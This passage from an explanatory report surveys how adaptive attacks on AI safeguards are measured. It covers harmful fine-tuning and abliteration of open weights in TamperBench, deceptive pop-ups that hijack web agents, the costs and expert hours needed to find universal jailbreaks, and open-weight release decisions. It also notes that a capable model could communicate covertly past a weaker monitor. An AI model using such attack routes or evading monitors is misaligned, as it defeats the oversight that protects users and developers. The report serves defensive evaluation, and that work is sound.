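When a defence withstands an adaptive attack, the result still needs careful interpretation, as Narisetty and colleagues' test of Progent shows. Progent checks every action an agent proposes against rules enforced outside the model, so it may still block an attacker who has persuaded the model. With a small open-weight agent, Progent cut the success rate of fixed attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and a handwritten adaptive attack succeeded 2.6% of the time.

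This is encouraging, but an attacker who knew both the fixed and the adaptive attack would use the fixed one, so the adaptive attack did not find the worst case. Narisetty and colleagues tried only one template and left stronger, optimized attacks for later. They consider the result consistent with outside rules being harder to beat than detectors, but not proof of it.

### TamperBench: the procedure for published weights

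An attacker who changes a model's weights can also ruin the model, so tests of tampering need one more safeguard. Hossain and colleagues built a rule for this into TamperBench, which they used to test 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, including five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with added defences.

The nine kinds of tampering fall into four groups:

- Two attacks fine-tune the model on harmful examples, one by changing all the weights and the other with LoRA.
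- Four more are variants of harmful fine-tuning. One uses training data in another language, and three train the model to comply with particular kinds of jailbreak.
- Two fine-tune it on harmless text, to see whether ordinary customization weakens the safeguards by accident.
- One leaves the weights alone and optimizes the numerical form in which the model receives a prompt.

Hossain and colleagues ran 40 trials for each pairing of a model with a fine-tuning attack, varying settings such as the learning rate and the number of steps (up to 1,024), for a total of 6,720 trials across the eight fine-tuning attacks. They did not tune the ninth attack because each run took too much computation. Varying the settings matters because a defence can resist an attack at one learning rate and fail at another.

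After each trial, they measured harmfulness with StrongREJECT, which scores replies to harmful requests from 0 to 1. A high score means that the model complied and gave a specific, convincing answer. They measured utility with 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning.

### Why lost utility needs a cap

Hossain and colleagues discarded every trial in which the model lost more than 10% of its original MMLU-Pro score. From the remaining trials, they reported the one with the highest harmfulness.

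Without the cap, the search would choose whichever settings produced the most harmful-looking replies. For Qwen3-8B, the winning run of full fine-tuning lowered the MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%. With the cap, the tampered model had to score at least about 53%, so it was still capable enough to be useful to an attacker.

The cap also allows a fair test of self-destructing defences such as SEAM. Without it, an attack that leaves the model ruined could count as a success for the attacker, when it should count as a success for the defence.

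However, the cap compares the tampered model with the same model just before the attack, so it does not count any damage the defence did before release. The tester has to report that loss separately. General knowledge is also only a rough measure of whether someone could use the model for harm. Across 48 combinations of model and attack, a large fall in MMLU-Pro usually came with large falls in mathematics, coding, conversation and following instructions, but it was unrelated to scores on a test of biology research skills.

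### What the retests found

All 21 models failed, with the most effective attack on each raising harmfulness above 0.74 even with the cap. For 14 of them, that attack was one that trains a model to comply with jailbreaks. Fine-tuning on harmless text also weakened safeguards, though less.

TAR was the only one of the five defended Llama models that clearly lowered the worst case, by 0.12 from the undefended model's 0.88. After malicious tampering, it also refused 38% of the time, compared with 10% for the undefended model. But before any attack, it scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, while the undefended model scored about 0.45. Part of the gap came from answers in the wrong format. When another language model graded the answers and ignored the format, TAR's score rose to 0.24, still well below the others.

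TAR's measured benefit depends on the grader. With a different version of the StrongREJECT grader, TAR's average harmfulness across the malicious attacks was 0.41, compared with 0.76 for the undefended model. This average suggests a much larger benefit than the worst case does, but an attacker free to choose would use the attack that works best.

These results came from models that the defences' own developers had released. Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to three models with 8 billion parameters, using the settings in the original papers. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, TAR lowered average harmfulness after malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79, and had no effect on the other two models. Booster's scores were within 0.04 of the undefended scores on the two post-trained models. CTRL and T-Vaccine reduced the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to below 0.10 and still left the models harmful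 after tampering.

Those settings may not have suited the new models, and some of the defences were designed for weaker attackers. Hossain and colleagues therefore tuned Booster and a version of TAR against a weakened attack, with at most 64 steps and only 2% harmful data. They then searched again for the best attack on each tuned defence.

Under the weakened attack, tuning Booster cut harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the base version of Llama-3-8B. Under the full-strength LoRA attack, harmfulness was at least 0.82 for every defence and setting.

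Booster's result fits its intended use, because a company that fine-tunes models for its customers controls the training and can limit the number of steps. The full-strength test is the relevant one for published weights.

Hossain and colleagues tested only defences that try to preserve refusals. TamperBench can also evaluate models whose developers filtered dangerous knowledge out of the training data, but they did not study that approach, so their results are not evidence against it. Most of the models they tested have 8 billion parameters or fewer. In shorter searches on two larger models, harmful LoRA fine-tuning raised harmfulness to 0.86 on Qwen3-32B and 0.93 on Llama-3-70B-Instruct, so size alone did not protect them.

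Low scores for very small models can also be misleading. After tampering, the Qwen3-0.6B base model averaged 0.76 and the Qwen3-8B base model averaged 0.84, but they refused about equally often. The smaller model scored lower mainly because its answers were vaguer and less convincing.

### The same test for web agents

The procedure also works for agents that use websites. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, November 2026) tested defences against deceptive pop-ups. The pop-ups looked like ordinary notices, but their buttons led to a harmful download or to a page controlled by the attacker.

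The attacker knew how each defence worked but could not see its weights. An automated optimizer revised each pop-up against each defence, using up to ten evaluations. The researchers then ran the chosen version three more times so that one lucky result would not decide the outcome. They judged success from web addresses, the agent's actions and server logs. If a defence could raise an alarm, an attack counted as successful only if the harmful action came before the alarm.

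Both agents in the test used the small open-weight model Qwen3-VL-8B. One saw only screenshots, while the other also received a list of the page's buttons and links. The table shows how often the attacker succeeded against three of the defences.

| Defence | Page elements, fixed attack | Page elements, adaptive | Screenshots only, fixed attack | Screenshots only, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SnapGuard | 15.9% | 80.6% | 24.3% | 78.3% |
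| DeAction | 70.4% | 74.1% | 60.9% | 88.3% |
| In-Context Defense | 90.9% | 95.2% | 36.9% | 69.8% |

The other defences made little difference even against the fixed attack, which succeeded about 90% of the time without a defence. Averaged over all the defences, the adaptive attack succeeded about 92% of the time against each agent.

SnapGuard shows how a static test can give a good result for the wrong reason. Nearly all its alarms came from a check on how visually simple the page was, and most of the fixed test pages happened to fall below the check's threshold. An attacker could change a page's appearance without changing its purpose.

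Pop-ups optimized against one agent also worked, unchanged, against agents built on two other models, with average success rates between 84% and 95%. Limiting how often attackers can query an agent may therefore give little protection if they can practise on a similar one. All three models were fairly small, however, so the results may not apply to agents built on the strongest models.

Measuring utility changed the conclusions again. DeAction, which blocks actions unrelated to the user's task, raised alarms in 43 of 60 ordinary runs with the agent that received page elements, but in 5 of 60 with the other agent.

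Zhang and colleagues also retrained a detector called WARD on their attack pages. The attack's success rate fell from 87.0% to zero for one agent and from 91.5% to zero for the other. But the retrained detector also flagged 76.7% and 38.9% of harmless pop-ups, up from 1.1% for both. The starting figures match the results for the fixed pages, so the zeros also seem to come from a static test. To find out whether the retraining works, testers would have to let the attacker adapt to the new detector.

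## Choosing numbers that stay meaningful when the attacker improves

Developers often report the result of an adaptive test as a single attack success rate. That number describes one attacker with one budget at one time, so it can become outdated even if the defence doesn't change. GPT-5.6 resisted practically every attack from a 2025 prompt-injection competition, but in a benchmark built from the 2026 competitions, attackers broke GPT-5.6 Sol in 27% of cases within 15 attempts.

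A result stays useful for longer if it reports the resources the attacker used, because readers can then consider what an attacker with more resources or skill would achieve. Researchers can report these resources in several ways, but each can make a weak defence look strong.

### Success as a curve over budget

A *budget curve* shows the share of test cases that the attacker has broken after spending a given amount:

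$$S(b)=\frac{\text{test cases broken at a cost of at most } b}{\text{all test cases}}$$

The budget *b* can be measured in queries, tokens, dollars or working hours. The steeper the curve at a given budget, the more an attacker gains from a little more of the same effort.

Wallace and colleagues drew a curve of this kind for the ten data-theft tasks on which GPT-5.5 stalled and GPT-Red did not. They counted the tokens each attacker used and ran each attacker three times. On the easy tasks alone, the two attackers would have looked equally good.

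A flat curve may only mean that this particular attacker has stopped finding new attacks. The developer also chooses where the curve ends, and can stop just before it starts to climb. The curve also depends on how the attacker's effort is measured. GPT-Red practised on a simulation before it attacked the vending machine in OpenAI's office, so counting only messages to the real machine would greatly understate the effort involved.

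### A thousand attempts at 0.05%

GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, or one in 2,000. If every attempt has that chance of success and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 1,000 of them succeeds at least once with probability

$$1-(1-0.0005)^{1000}=1-0.9995^{1000}\approx 0.39$$

The probability is about 5% for 100 attempts and 92% for 5,000.

Real attempts are not independent. Some targets are much harder to break than others, so the formula's answer is usually too high for a whole set of test cases. For example, an average success rate of 0.05% could mean that attacks succeed 1% of the time in 5% of the cases and never in the rest. After 1,000 attempts on each case, the attacker would have broken nearly all the vulnerable cases and none of the others, which is about 5% of the whole set, while the formula gives 39%.

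The results for Claude Opus 4.5 on a prompt-injection benchmark, which Gray Swan ran and Anthropic published, fit this pattern. The success rate for a single attempt was 4.7%. If every attempt had independently had that chance, the success rate would have risen to 38% with ten attempts and 99% with a hundred. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63.0%.

Learning has the opposite effect, because each failure can make the next attempt better. In one of Wallace and colleagues' examples, GPT-Red had to extract a secret four-digit PIN and learned to narrow down the possibilities with each query. A random guess has a one in 10,000 chance of being right, but an attacker who can halve the remaining possibilities with each yes-or-no answer needs at most 14 queries to find the PIN.

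Slower learning also makes a large difference. If the chance of success rises steadily from 0.05% on the first attempt to 0.5% on the thousandth, the probability of at least one success is about 94%. So 39% is too low for a learning attacker who keeps working on one vulnerable target. The gap will be smaller if the attacker tuned its attacks on the same defender before the test, since the 0.05% then includes some of the learning.

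The expected number of successes is the same whether or not the attempts are independent. If a service receives a million attempts and each has a 0.05% chance of success, the operator should expect 500 successes. For a large service, this expected number may matter more than the chance of a single success.

### Recovery time and the trouble with steps

For published weights, the budget is the amount of fine-tuning, and the curve shows how much of a suppressed ability the attacker has restored. Recovery time is the amount of fine-tuning needed to restore the ability to a chosen level. It measures how long a safeguard delays the attacker, but a developer can lengthen it by choosing a higher level.

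Many papers give recovery time in training steps, but the number of tokens in a step varies. An attacker who trains for 2,000 steps with 16 examples of 250 tokens per step uses 8 million tokens. With 128 examples of 1,000 tokens per step, the same number of steps uses 256 million, or 32 times as many.

A large number of steps can also take little time and money. The smaller of these runs takes about 400 quadrillion operations on a model with 8 billion parameters, by the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. A chip that performs 200 trillion operations a second would finish in about half an hour. If it rents for $3 an hour, the attack costs less than $2. The larger run would cost about $50 and take around two hours on eight such chips. This agrees with Casper and colleagues' estimate that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

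Published claims are hard to compare when some count training examples and others count training steps. Casper and colleagues observe that developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, while the best defences in tests by other researchers have withstood only several hundred steps. These results may be closer than they look, because 10,000 examples at 16 per step make 625 steps. Readers need to know the number of examples per step to compare them.

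Tokens and total computation are better units, but a ratio can still mislead. For example, DETER's twentyfold advantage over document filtering amounted to only about 2 million tokens of fine-tuning.

It is also easy to overlook the compute needed to find a good attack. For example, the recovery times that Glarou and Jaggi report cover only the run with the best settings, which is appropriate for a worst case. An attacker who had to try 40 settings, as Hossain and colleagues did for each attack they tuned, could use up to 40 times as much compute. Anyone who copied the best settings afterwards would need only one run.

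### The price of a jailbreak

Attacks that use different mixtures of queries, computation and labour can be compared by their cost in money. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) estimated what an attacker would pay to find a *universal jailbreak*, a method that works across many harmful requests without being redesigned for each one. The researchers, working with the safety organization FAR.AI, counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of requests in at least one of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives and cyber.

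The researchers started with 67 techniques, such as role-play and encoding, mostly adapted from public sources. A program combined these at random into 1,000 candidate jailbreaks, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500. They screened all 1,500 on small samples of requests and ran the full test only on the candidates that did well. The table gives the number of universal jailbreaks they found in mid-2026. The lower bound of $14,000 comes from FAR.AI's summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

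| Model | Random search, out of 1,000 | Chosen by the expert, out of 500 | Estimated cost by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The $14,000 figure is a statistical lower bound on the cost of finding a jailbreak, and nobody found one for that amount. The bound accounts for the limited number of attempts. When 1,000 random candidates all fail, the 95% confidence interval still allows for up to about 0.4% of all possible candidates, or one in 260, to work.

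The bound also applies only to attackers who search in this way. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies because running them on every request would have cost too much. They note that such attacks can be especially effective against the most robust models, so an adaptive attacker might find a jailbreak for less than $14,000.

For the weaker models, the price depends heavily on the attacker's skill. The expert's candidates worked 77% of the time against Grok 4.5, compared with 6.3% for random ones. A skilled attacker would therefore waste far fewer attempts than the $58 estimate assumes, though that attacker's time also costs money.

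Grading errors probably make the models look safer than they are. Three automated graders had to agree before a reply counted as a success. In a check against human labels on 600 replies, they counted 2.3% of failures as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes. If those error rates applied evenly, a jailbreak would have to work about 98% of the time to score above 75%.

Because of the 75% threshold, a developer could also remove a jailbreak from the count by reducing its success rate from 80% to 70%, although an attacker would hardly notice the difference. The totals can hide differences between domains too. Expert-chosen jailbreaks for biology fell from ten on Grok 4.3 to none on Grok 4.5, but the newer model did about as badly or worse in the other four domains.

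### Expert hours to a first success

Some attacks depend more on skilled work than on computing power. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) measures how long an expert red-teamer takes to find a universal jailbreak that makes a model comply with a high share of the requests its developer trained it to refuse.

The main comparison is between two leading systems released six months apart. For biological misuse, the expert broke the earlier system in ten minutes using a publicly known weakness, but needed more than seven hours and a new attack to break the later one. The time required rose about fortyfold, in one of the most heavily defended areas.

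The table adds three later or more specific results. The second comparison comes from *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by Xander Davies of the institute. The GPT-5.5 figure is from The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, and the GPT-5.6 figure is from OpenAI's system card for that model.

| Model | Type of request | Time to a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier leading system | Biological | 10 minutes |
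| Leading system released six months later | Biological | over 7 hours |
| Model in the talk | Biological | about 5 hours |
| Same model | Other harmful requests | about 10 minutes |
| GPT-5.5 | Cyber | 6 hours |
| GPT-5.6 | Cyber | often within hours |

These figures don't form a single trend, because the models, subjects and conditions differ. The institute found a universal cyber jailbreak for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing, but its testers could read the safety monitor's reasoning and OpenAI's exact policy wording, and they saw immediately how the filters had classified each attempt. A real attacker would lack this help and would probably need longer to find a jailbreak.

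OpenAI worked to fix the reported jailbreaks before launch, although the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. Those fixes help explain why Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol a few weeks later, when they tested the released model with fixed attacks and no inside information. Their result shows that the model resists common tricks, but well-informed experts could still break its safeguards, as the institute's testing shows.

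A measurement of the hours needed to find a jailbreak is also very uncertain if it comes from one test. Suppose an expert finds a jailbreak every seven hours on average and is equally likely to succeed at any moment. The time to the first success would then fall between 11 minutes and 26 hours in 95% of tests. The later system in the institute's comparison needed a new kind of attack, so the improvement is probably real, but two tests are too few to establish that it was fortyfold. Several experts working separately would give a better estimate.

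Expert hours measure the effort needed to find a jailbreak, but not to use it. Once someone publishes a jailbreak, others can copy it in minutes and use it until the developer fixes it. Attackers may also be able to replace some expert time with computing power. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced a technique that automatically generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

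The computing power a developer uses for testing is a weaker measure of how hard an attack is. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on A100 chips to search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, then tested the best one on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded 10.0% of the time at first and 0% after OpenAI strengthened them.

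That zero applies only to the attack OpenAI had just fixed. The institute's experts kept finding new attacks within hours, which shows that a very large automated search can miss what a different kind of attacker finds quickly.

### Worst case, average case and unfamiliar attackers

A test with several attacks can report the success rate of the best attack or the average across all of them. The best attack matters most for published weights, because an attacker can try them all and keep what works. Hossain and colleagues also report the average across malicious attacks, which gives some idea of how much an attacker must search to find one that works.

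Developers can lower the average attack success rate by adding weak attacks to the test. If one attack succeeds 90% of the time and another 10%, the average is 50%. Adding eight more attacks that succeed 10% of the time lowers the average to 18%, although the model is just as easy to break.

A worst-case score is harder to dilute, but it tends to rise with the number of attacks the testers try, partly through luck. Suppose 40 versions of an attack all have a true harmfulness score of 0.50, and random variation typically moves each measurement by 0.05. The highest of the 40 measurements will average about 0.61. Testers can correct for this by running the highest-scoring version again with new random choices and reporting the new result.

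The worst-case harmfulness score can also hide differences between models. It was above 0.74 for all 21 models that Hossain and colleagues tested, so it shows that every model failed but helps less in choosing between them. The score also depends on the utility cap. When they allowed the tampered model to lose 20% of its general ability instead of 10%, the highest harmfulness scores rose, especially for Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B.

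Neither figure is much use if the defender trained on the same attacks, so developers should also report results for held-out attackers, with the same budget and definition of success. The gap between results for familiar and held-out attackers shows how much of the protection comes from recognizing old attacks. Once the developer uses the held-out results to improve the model, those attackers are no longer held out. A developer can also make the gap look small by choosing a held-out attacker that closely resembles the old one.

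### Predicting success from the attacker's ability

If attack success rose predictably with the attacker's general ability, a developer could estimate how well a defence would work against next year's models. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) looked for this relationship using language models as both attackers and targets. It measured ability by scores on MMLU-Pro, the test of knowledge and reasoning that Hossain and colleagues also used.

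For a fixed set of targets, an attacker's average success rose linearly with its MMLU-Pro score. More capable targets were harder to break. Success depended on the capability gap between attacker and target. Attackers remained effective while they were at least as capable as the target, but lost their advantage once the target overtook them. The paper used this pattern to forecast the success of a human attacker, modelled as scoring 89.8% on MMLU-Pro. If the pattern held, people would find it increasingly hard to jailbreak models that scored above that level.

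Google DeepMind's later tests of four Gemini models support the part about attackers, since the strongest attacker did best against every defender. An unchanged defence will therefore probably get weaker as attackers get better models.

The evidence gives less support to the part about targets. The AI Security Institute compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of scientific knowledge, with their resistance to attacks by people in a public competition. GPQA scores explained only about a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). Timm and colleagues found that the cost of a jailbreak differed more than a hundredfold between leading models tested within a few weeks of each other. The institute concludes that robustness depends mostly on how much effort developers put into safeguards.

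A model's greater ability can even help the attacker. A capable model may understand a rare language or encoding that the weaker model monitoring it cannot read, so the attacker and the capable model can communicate without the monitor noticing.

The straight line also cannot continue indefinitely, since neither the success rate nor the MMLU-Pro score can go above 100%. Once most models score close to the maximum, the test can no longer be used to distinguish a strong attacker from a stronger one. A general knowledge test also does not measure the effect of specialized training, such as the training that made GPT-Red a much better attacker than GPT-5.5.

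A developer can tell from these trends that an old result will probably become too optimistic, but the trends are too rough to replace a new test, especially for a model with several layers of protection.

### A reporting template

A useful report should give the attacker, what the attacker knew, the budget, the success curve and its uncertainty, the effect on utility, and the date. The date matters even when the model version has a fixed name, because a company can change a hosted model's filters at any time. The table applies this template to Timm and colleagues' test of GPT-5.6 Sol.

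| Entry | What the researchers report | What they leave unreported |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Fixed combinations of 67 jailbreak techniques, 1,000 random and 500 chosen by an expert | Results for an attacker that adapts to the model's replies |
| Knowledge | Mostly public techniques; ordinary access through the API; no access to weights | Nothing major |
| Budget | 1,500 candidates, with up to 72 harmful requests in each of five domains | Nothing major |
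| Success curve and uncertainty | No universal jailbreak among the random candidates (95% interval: 0% to 0.4%) or the expert's; estimated cost over $14,000 | Success at smaller and larger budgets |
| Utility | No result | How often the model refuses harmless requests |
| Date and version | Week of 13 July 2026; medium reasoning effort for the first screening, high for any later stage | Nothing major |

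The zero is weaker evidence without a utility result. The lack of an adaptive attacker matters even more to anyone deciding whether to rely on these safeguards, because the AI Security Institute had broken GPT-5.6 in every round of its own tests before launch.

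## Deciding on release and on when to test again

All 21 open-weight models in TamperBench failed against at least one attack, so a developer who waits for an unbreakable safeguard will probably never publish a model. The developer can more usefully ask how much harm somebody could do with the model after a realistic attack, and how much of that harm is already possible without it. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls the difference the *marginal risk* of a release. It can be negative, for instance if a model helps defenders more than attackers.

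### Comparing the right versions

In this invented example, a test scores dangerous ability from 0 to 100, and a lab compares its new model with the best open-weight model already released.

| Model | As released | After an attacker removes the safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| New model | 20 | 62 |
| Best existing open model | 45 | 60 |

If the lab compares the two models as released, its own looks safer, at 20 against 45. If it attacks only its own model, the release seems to add 17 points, at 62 against 45. But an attacker can tamper with either model, so the lab should compare the scores after tampering, 62 and 60, which differ by 2 points.

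Deciding which alternatives to include is harder. A closed model may be far more capable, but its provider can block requests and close accounts. If the lab treats closed models as freely available, almost any open release looks harmless, but if it leaves them out, it overlooks attackers who can already jailbreak them.

Test scores also don't measure cost or convenience. A model that scores no higher than other models can still add risk if it runs on a laptop and the others need a server.

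### What OpenAI found before it released gpt-oss

OpenAI made this kind of comparison before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025. It imagined an attacker who had machine-learning expertise, suitable data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, but could not train a similar model from scratch. That is a much larger budget than the 500 steps of fine-tuning used in many tests of hardened models.

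The researchers first rewarded gpt-oss-120b for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. They then trained it further in two areas:

- In biology, it learned to answer questions with the help of a web browser. The training data included laboratory protocols in which another OpenAI model, o3, had planted errors for gpt-oss to find.
- In cybersecurity, it practised on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, which are puzzles about breaking into computer systems. The researchers kept the professional-level challenges for testing.

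They compared the biology results with those of three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, to see what gpt-oss would add. In both areas they also compared gpt-oss with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged below its "High" level of risk. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help creating known biological threats.

| | Biology | Cybersecurity |
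|---|---|---|
| Effect of the extra training | Substantial gains on many tests | A slight gain on professional challenges, within the margin of error |
| Compared with o3 | One point better on one of OpenAI's four tests and worse on the rest; about equal on SecureBio's tests | No better on any test |
| Compared with open models | Generally the most capable, often by a small margin | No comparison |

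OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological abilities of open models but did not advance them much. This conclusion contributed to its decision to publish the weights.

The researchers did not fine-tune the rival open models or give them the same tools. As in the comparison of 62 with 45 above, this probably exaggerates what gpt-oss added. The comparison with o3 could instead understate what gpt-oss can do, because a better attack might have got more out of it. OpenAI's training sets were fairly small, and it did not try more elaborate systems in which several agents divide the work.

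Most of the gain in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser, so an attacker with far less money could probably achieve much of it. In cybersecurity, the model often failed because it managed its time badly, misused its tools or stopped too soon. More training on security puzzles did little to correct these general weaknesses, but a better agent might not have them.

### Why the 2025 comparison is out of date

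The study compares gpt-oss with the models of mid-2025, and open models have improved greatly since then. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete an attack in OpenAI's simulated networks without hints. A year later an open-weight model completed one, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The simulations differed, but a developer releasing a model today has to compare it with models like K3.

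K3 also shows how much depends on the choice of alternatives. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes tests that the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), ran in July 2026. At the time, Moonshot was already offering K3 to users and planned to publish the weights later that month.

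K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for Z.AI's GLM-5.2. But in 41 tasks involving flaws in the engine that runs web code in Chrome, K3 never ran arbitrary code, while the strongest comparison models did so in 20 on average.

However, the testers had switched off the American closed models' outer safeguards, which ordinary attackers would have to get past. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. K3 may therefore have added more for someone without a jailbreak than the comparison with closed models suggests.

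### Whether other developers have run the same test

Casper and colleagues wrote in early 2026 that they knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported fine-tuning it for harm before release. Thinking Machines Lab has since reported doing this. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that the company published the weights of its Inkling model in July 2026 but held back those of the smaller Inkling-Small until it had finished testing.

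Thinking Machines Lab fine-tuned both models to comply with harmful requests, then tested them on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It found no help for attackers beyond what existing open models provide. Four outside organizations also tested Inkling, and the company considered whether the model's handling of images and sound, or the ease of customizing it, would make harmful abilities easier to use.

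Thinking Machines Lab's comparison is less informative than OpenAI's study. The lab describes training the models to comply, but not training them to become as capable as possible in each dangerous subject. It also published conclusions without scores, so outsiders cannot check how close the comparison was. Moonshot's comparison of K3.1 Pro with an uncut version did not include tampering.

### The safety gap

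A developer who tests only the released version may not notice that its models are becoming more dangerous. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured this problem in models from the Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 families, with between 0.5 and 405 billion parameters. They estimated each model's effective dangerous capability as

$$\text{share of harmful requests answered}\times\text{accuracy on hazardous subjects}$$

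The *safety gap* is how much this number changes when an attacker removes the safeguards. Dombrowski and colleagues removed them by fine-tuning on 51 harmful examples or by abliteration.

The original models typically answered fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests, while the altered ones answered up to 95%. Altering the models hardly changed their accuracy on biology questions, which rose with model size from about 55% for the smallest Llama model to 85% for the largest.

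The gap therefore grows as models get larger. If safeguards kept both of those Llama models to answering 5% of requests, they would look almost equally safe, at about 0.03 for the smaller and 0.04 for the larger. If both then answered 95%, the smaller would rise to about 0.52 and the larger to 0.81.

Fine-tuning also made answers to harmless questions 10 to 30 percentage points worse, although larger models lost less. Abliteration made them almost no worse, so the damage that tampering does to a model gives little protection against attackers.

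The measure is only a rough guide to harm. Accuracy is measured with four-option multiple-choice questions, so a model with no relevant knowledge would still score about 0.25 if it answered every question. And a model that can pick the right option may be unable to explain a whole procedure.

To decide on release, the developer needs the model's score after the attack, which it can compare with other models' scores after the same attack. The gap does not measure marginal risk, because a model released with no safeguards has a gap of zero, however dangerous it is.

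### What current frameworks recommend

Z.AI and Concordia AI's *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) calls for worst-case tests under malicious fine-tuning before any frontier open-weight model is released. It also calls for testers to have full access to the weights and to try other changes, such as pruning parts of the model or merging it with another. The UK AI Security Institute had already recommended full-access audits.

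The framework distinguishes ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and attackers with resources similar to the developer's. But a professional team can remove the safeguards once and upload the modified model for everyone else, so a developer should not assume that a difficult attack will benefit only the people who can carry it out.

The amount of testing depends on the model's ability. Z.AI and Concordia AI recommend the most intensive tests and outside audits for open models that surpass the best closed ones, and simpler evaluations for models far behind them. They then sort models into three zones:

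- Green means that the risk is broadly acceptable even if somebody strips the safeguards or fine-tunes the model for harm. The developer can publish the weights.
- Yellow means that the risk is tolerable only with further measures, such as staged release or access for approved users.
- Red means that the model has crossed a limit the developer set in advance, for example on help with biological weapons. The developer suspends the release.

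In research priorities published in July 2026, more than 100 contributors to an international exchange on AI safety in Singapore also called for testing worst-case misuse before release, including deliberate retraining for harm. These priorities are a research agenda and don't set conditions that a developer must meet.

*Guardrails Under Test*, an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at the US military academy at West Point, proposes testing models' resistance to abliteration before open release. It also argues for legal or other obligations on companies that run the models for customers.

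None of these proposals includes a formula for turning test scores into a decision. Z.AI and Concordia AI leave the final limit to an overall judgement that takes into account how well society can absorb the harm. For example, whether a model is acceptable could depend on whether DNA suppliers screen their orders.

### The cases for releasing, staging and withholding

A developer can have good reasons to publish a model despite some remaining risk. Hospitals can run it without sending patients' data to another company, and speakers of neglected languages can adapt it. Researchers can examine the weights directly, which is how they found the refusal signal that abliteration removes. Defenders also benefit, and Thinking Machines Lab notes that the winners of a US government cybersecurity competition had fine-tuned a model to find and fix software flaws.

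If the developer withholds the model, these benefits are lost, but attackers may still be able to do much of the harm with public models. This argument for release is strongest when the model adds little to what attackers can already download.

The argument that a release adds little marginal risk gets weaker when developers use it repeatedly. Suppose that models scoring 80 on a danger test would let novices cause mass casualties, and that the best open model scores 60. Five releases in a row could reach 80 by adding 4 points each, and each developer could truthfully call its own contribution small. OpenAI warns about this kind of gradual increase and recommends considering absolute as well as marginal risk. In practice, this means setting a limit that does not move when a competitor publishes a stronger model.

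The case for withholding the weights also depends on who might misuse them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that many users lack the skill or motivation to remove safeguards, but that highly motivated attackers are a concern. Attackers can also study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones. A lab that publishes one model and hosts a similar one may therefore make its hosted model easier to attack.

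Staged release is a compromise between releasing a model's weights openly and withholding them. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes making each model's degree of openness depend on demonstrated safety. The Centre for Future Generations suggests in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that more advanced systems would face stricter conditions, and that some weights might be available only to verified users for approved purposes.

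Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages in August 2026. Security partners tested the model first, other users then got access through Z.AI's servers, and the company published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Thinking Machines Lab suggests adding a stage in which customers can fine-tune the model on the developer's servers. The developer can then see what people can train the model to do while it's still possible to revoke their access.

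Casper and colleagues point out that a developer using this stage to learn about misuse usually wouldn't want to restrict the training data, because attackers would hide what they were doing. But an unrestricted service lets those attackers use the results until the developer stops them. A delay helps only if defenders use the time to fix software or improve their screening.

### What should trigger another test

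A release decision depends on what attackers could do at the time. The framework recommends retesting the affected parts after any important change in training data, training methods, architecture, tools or form of release. Developers make those changes themselves, but they also have to watch for changes elsewhere, and their options differ once the weights are public.

| Trigger | What to test again | What a host can do | What a publisher of weights can do |
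|---|---|---|---|
| New class of attack | Every safeguard the attack might bypass | Retrain the model, add a filter or suspend a feature | Warn users and hosting companies; protect the next model |
| Stronger attacker model | Adaptive attacks, at the old budget and a larger one | Strengthen the defences or limit access | Revise the published risk estimate; delay a successor |
| Cheaper fine-tuning method | The cost of tampering and the harm possible afterwards | Screen or pause customers' fine-tuning | Alert defenders; raise the standard for the next release |
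| New tool connected to the model | Harmful tasks that use the tool, and prompt injection through it | Restrict or disconnect the tool | Advise hosting companies; private users can ignore the advice |

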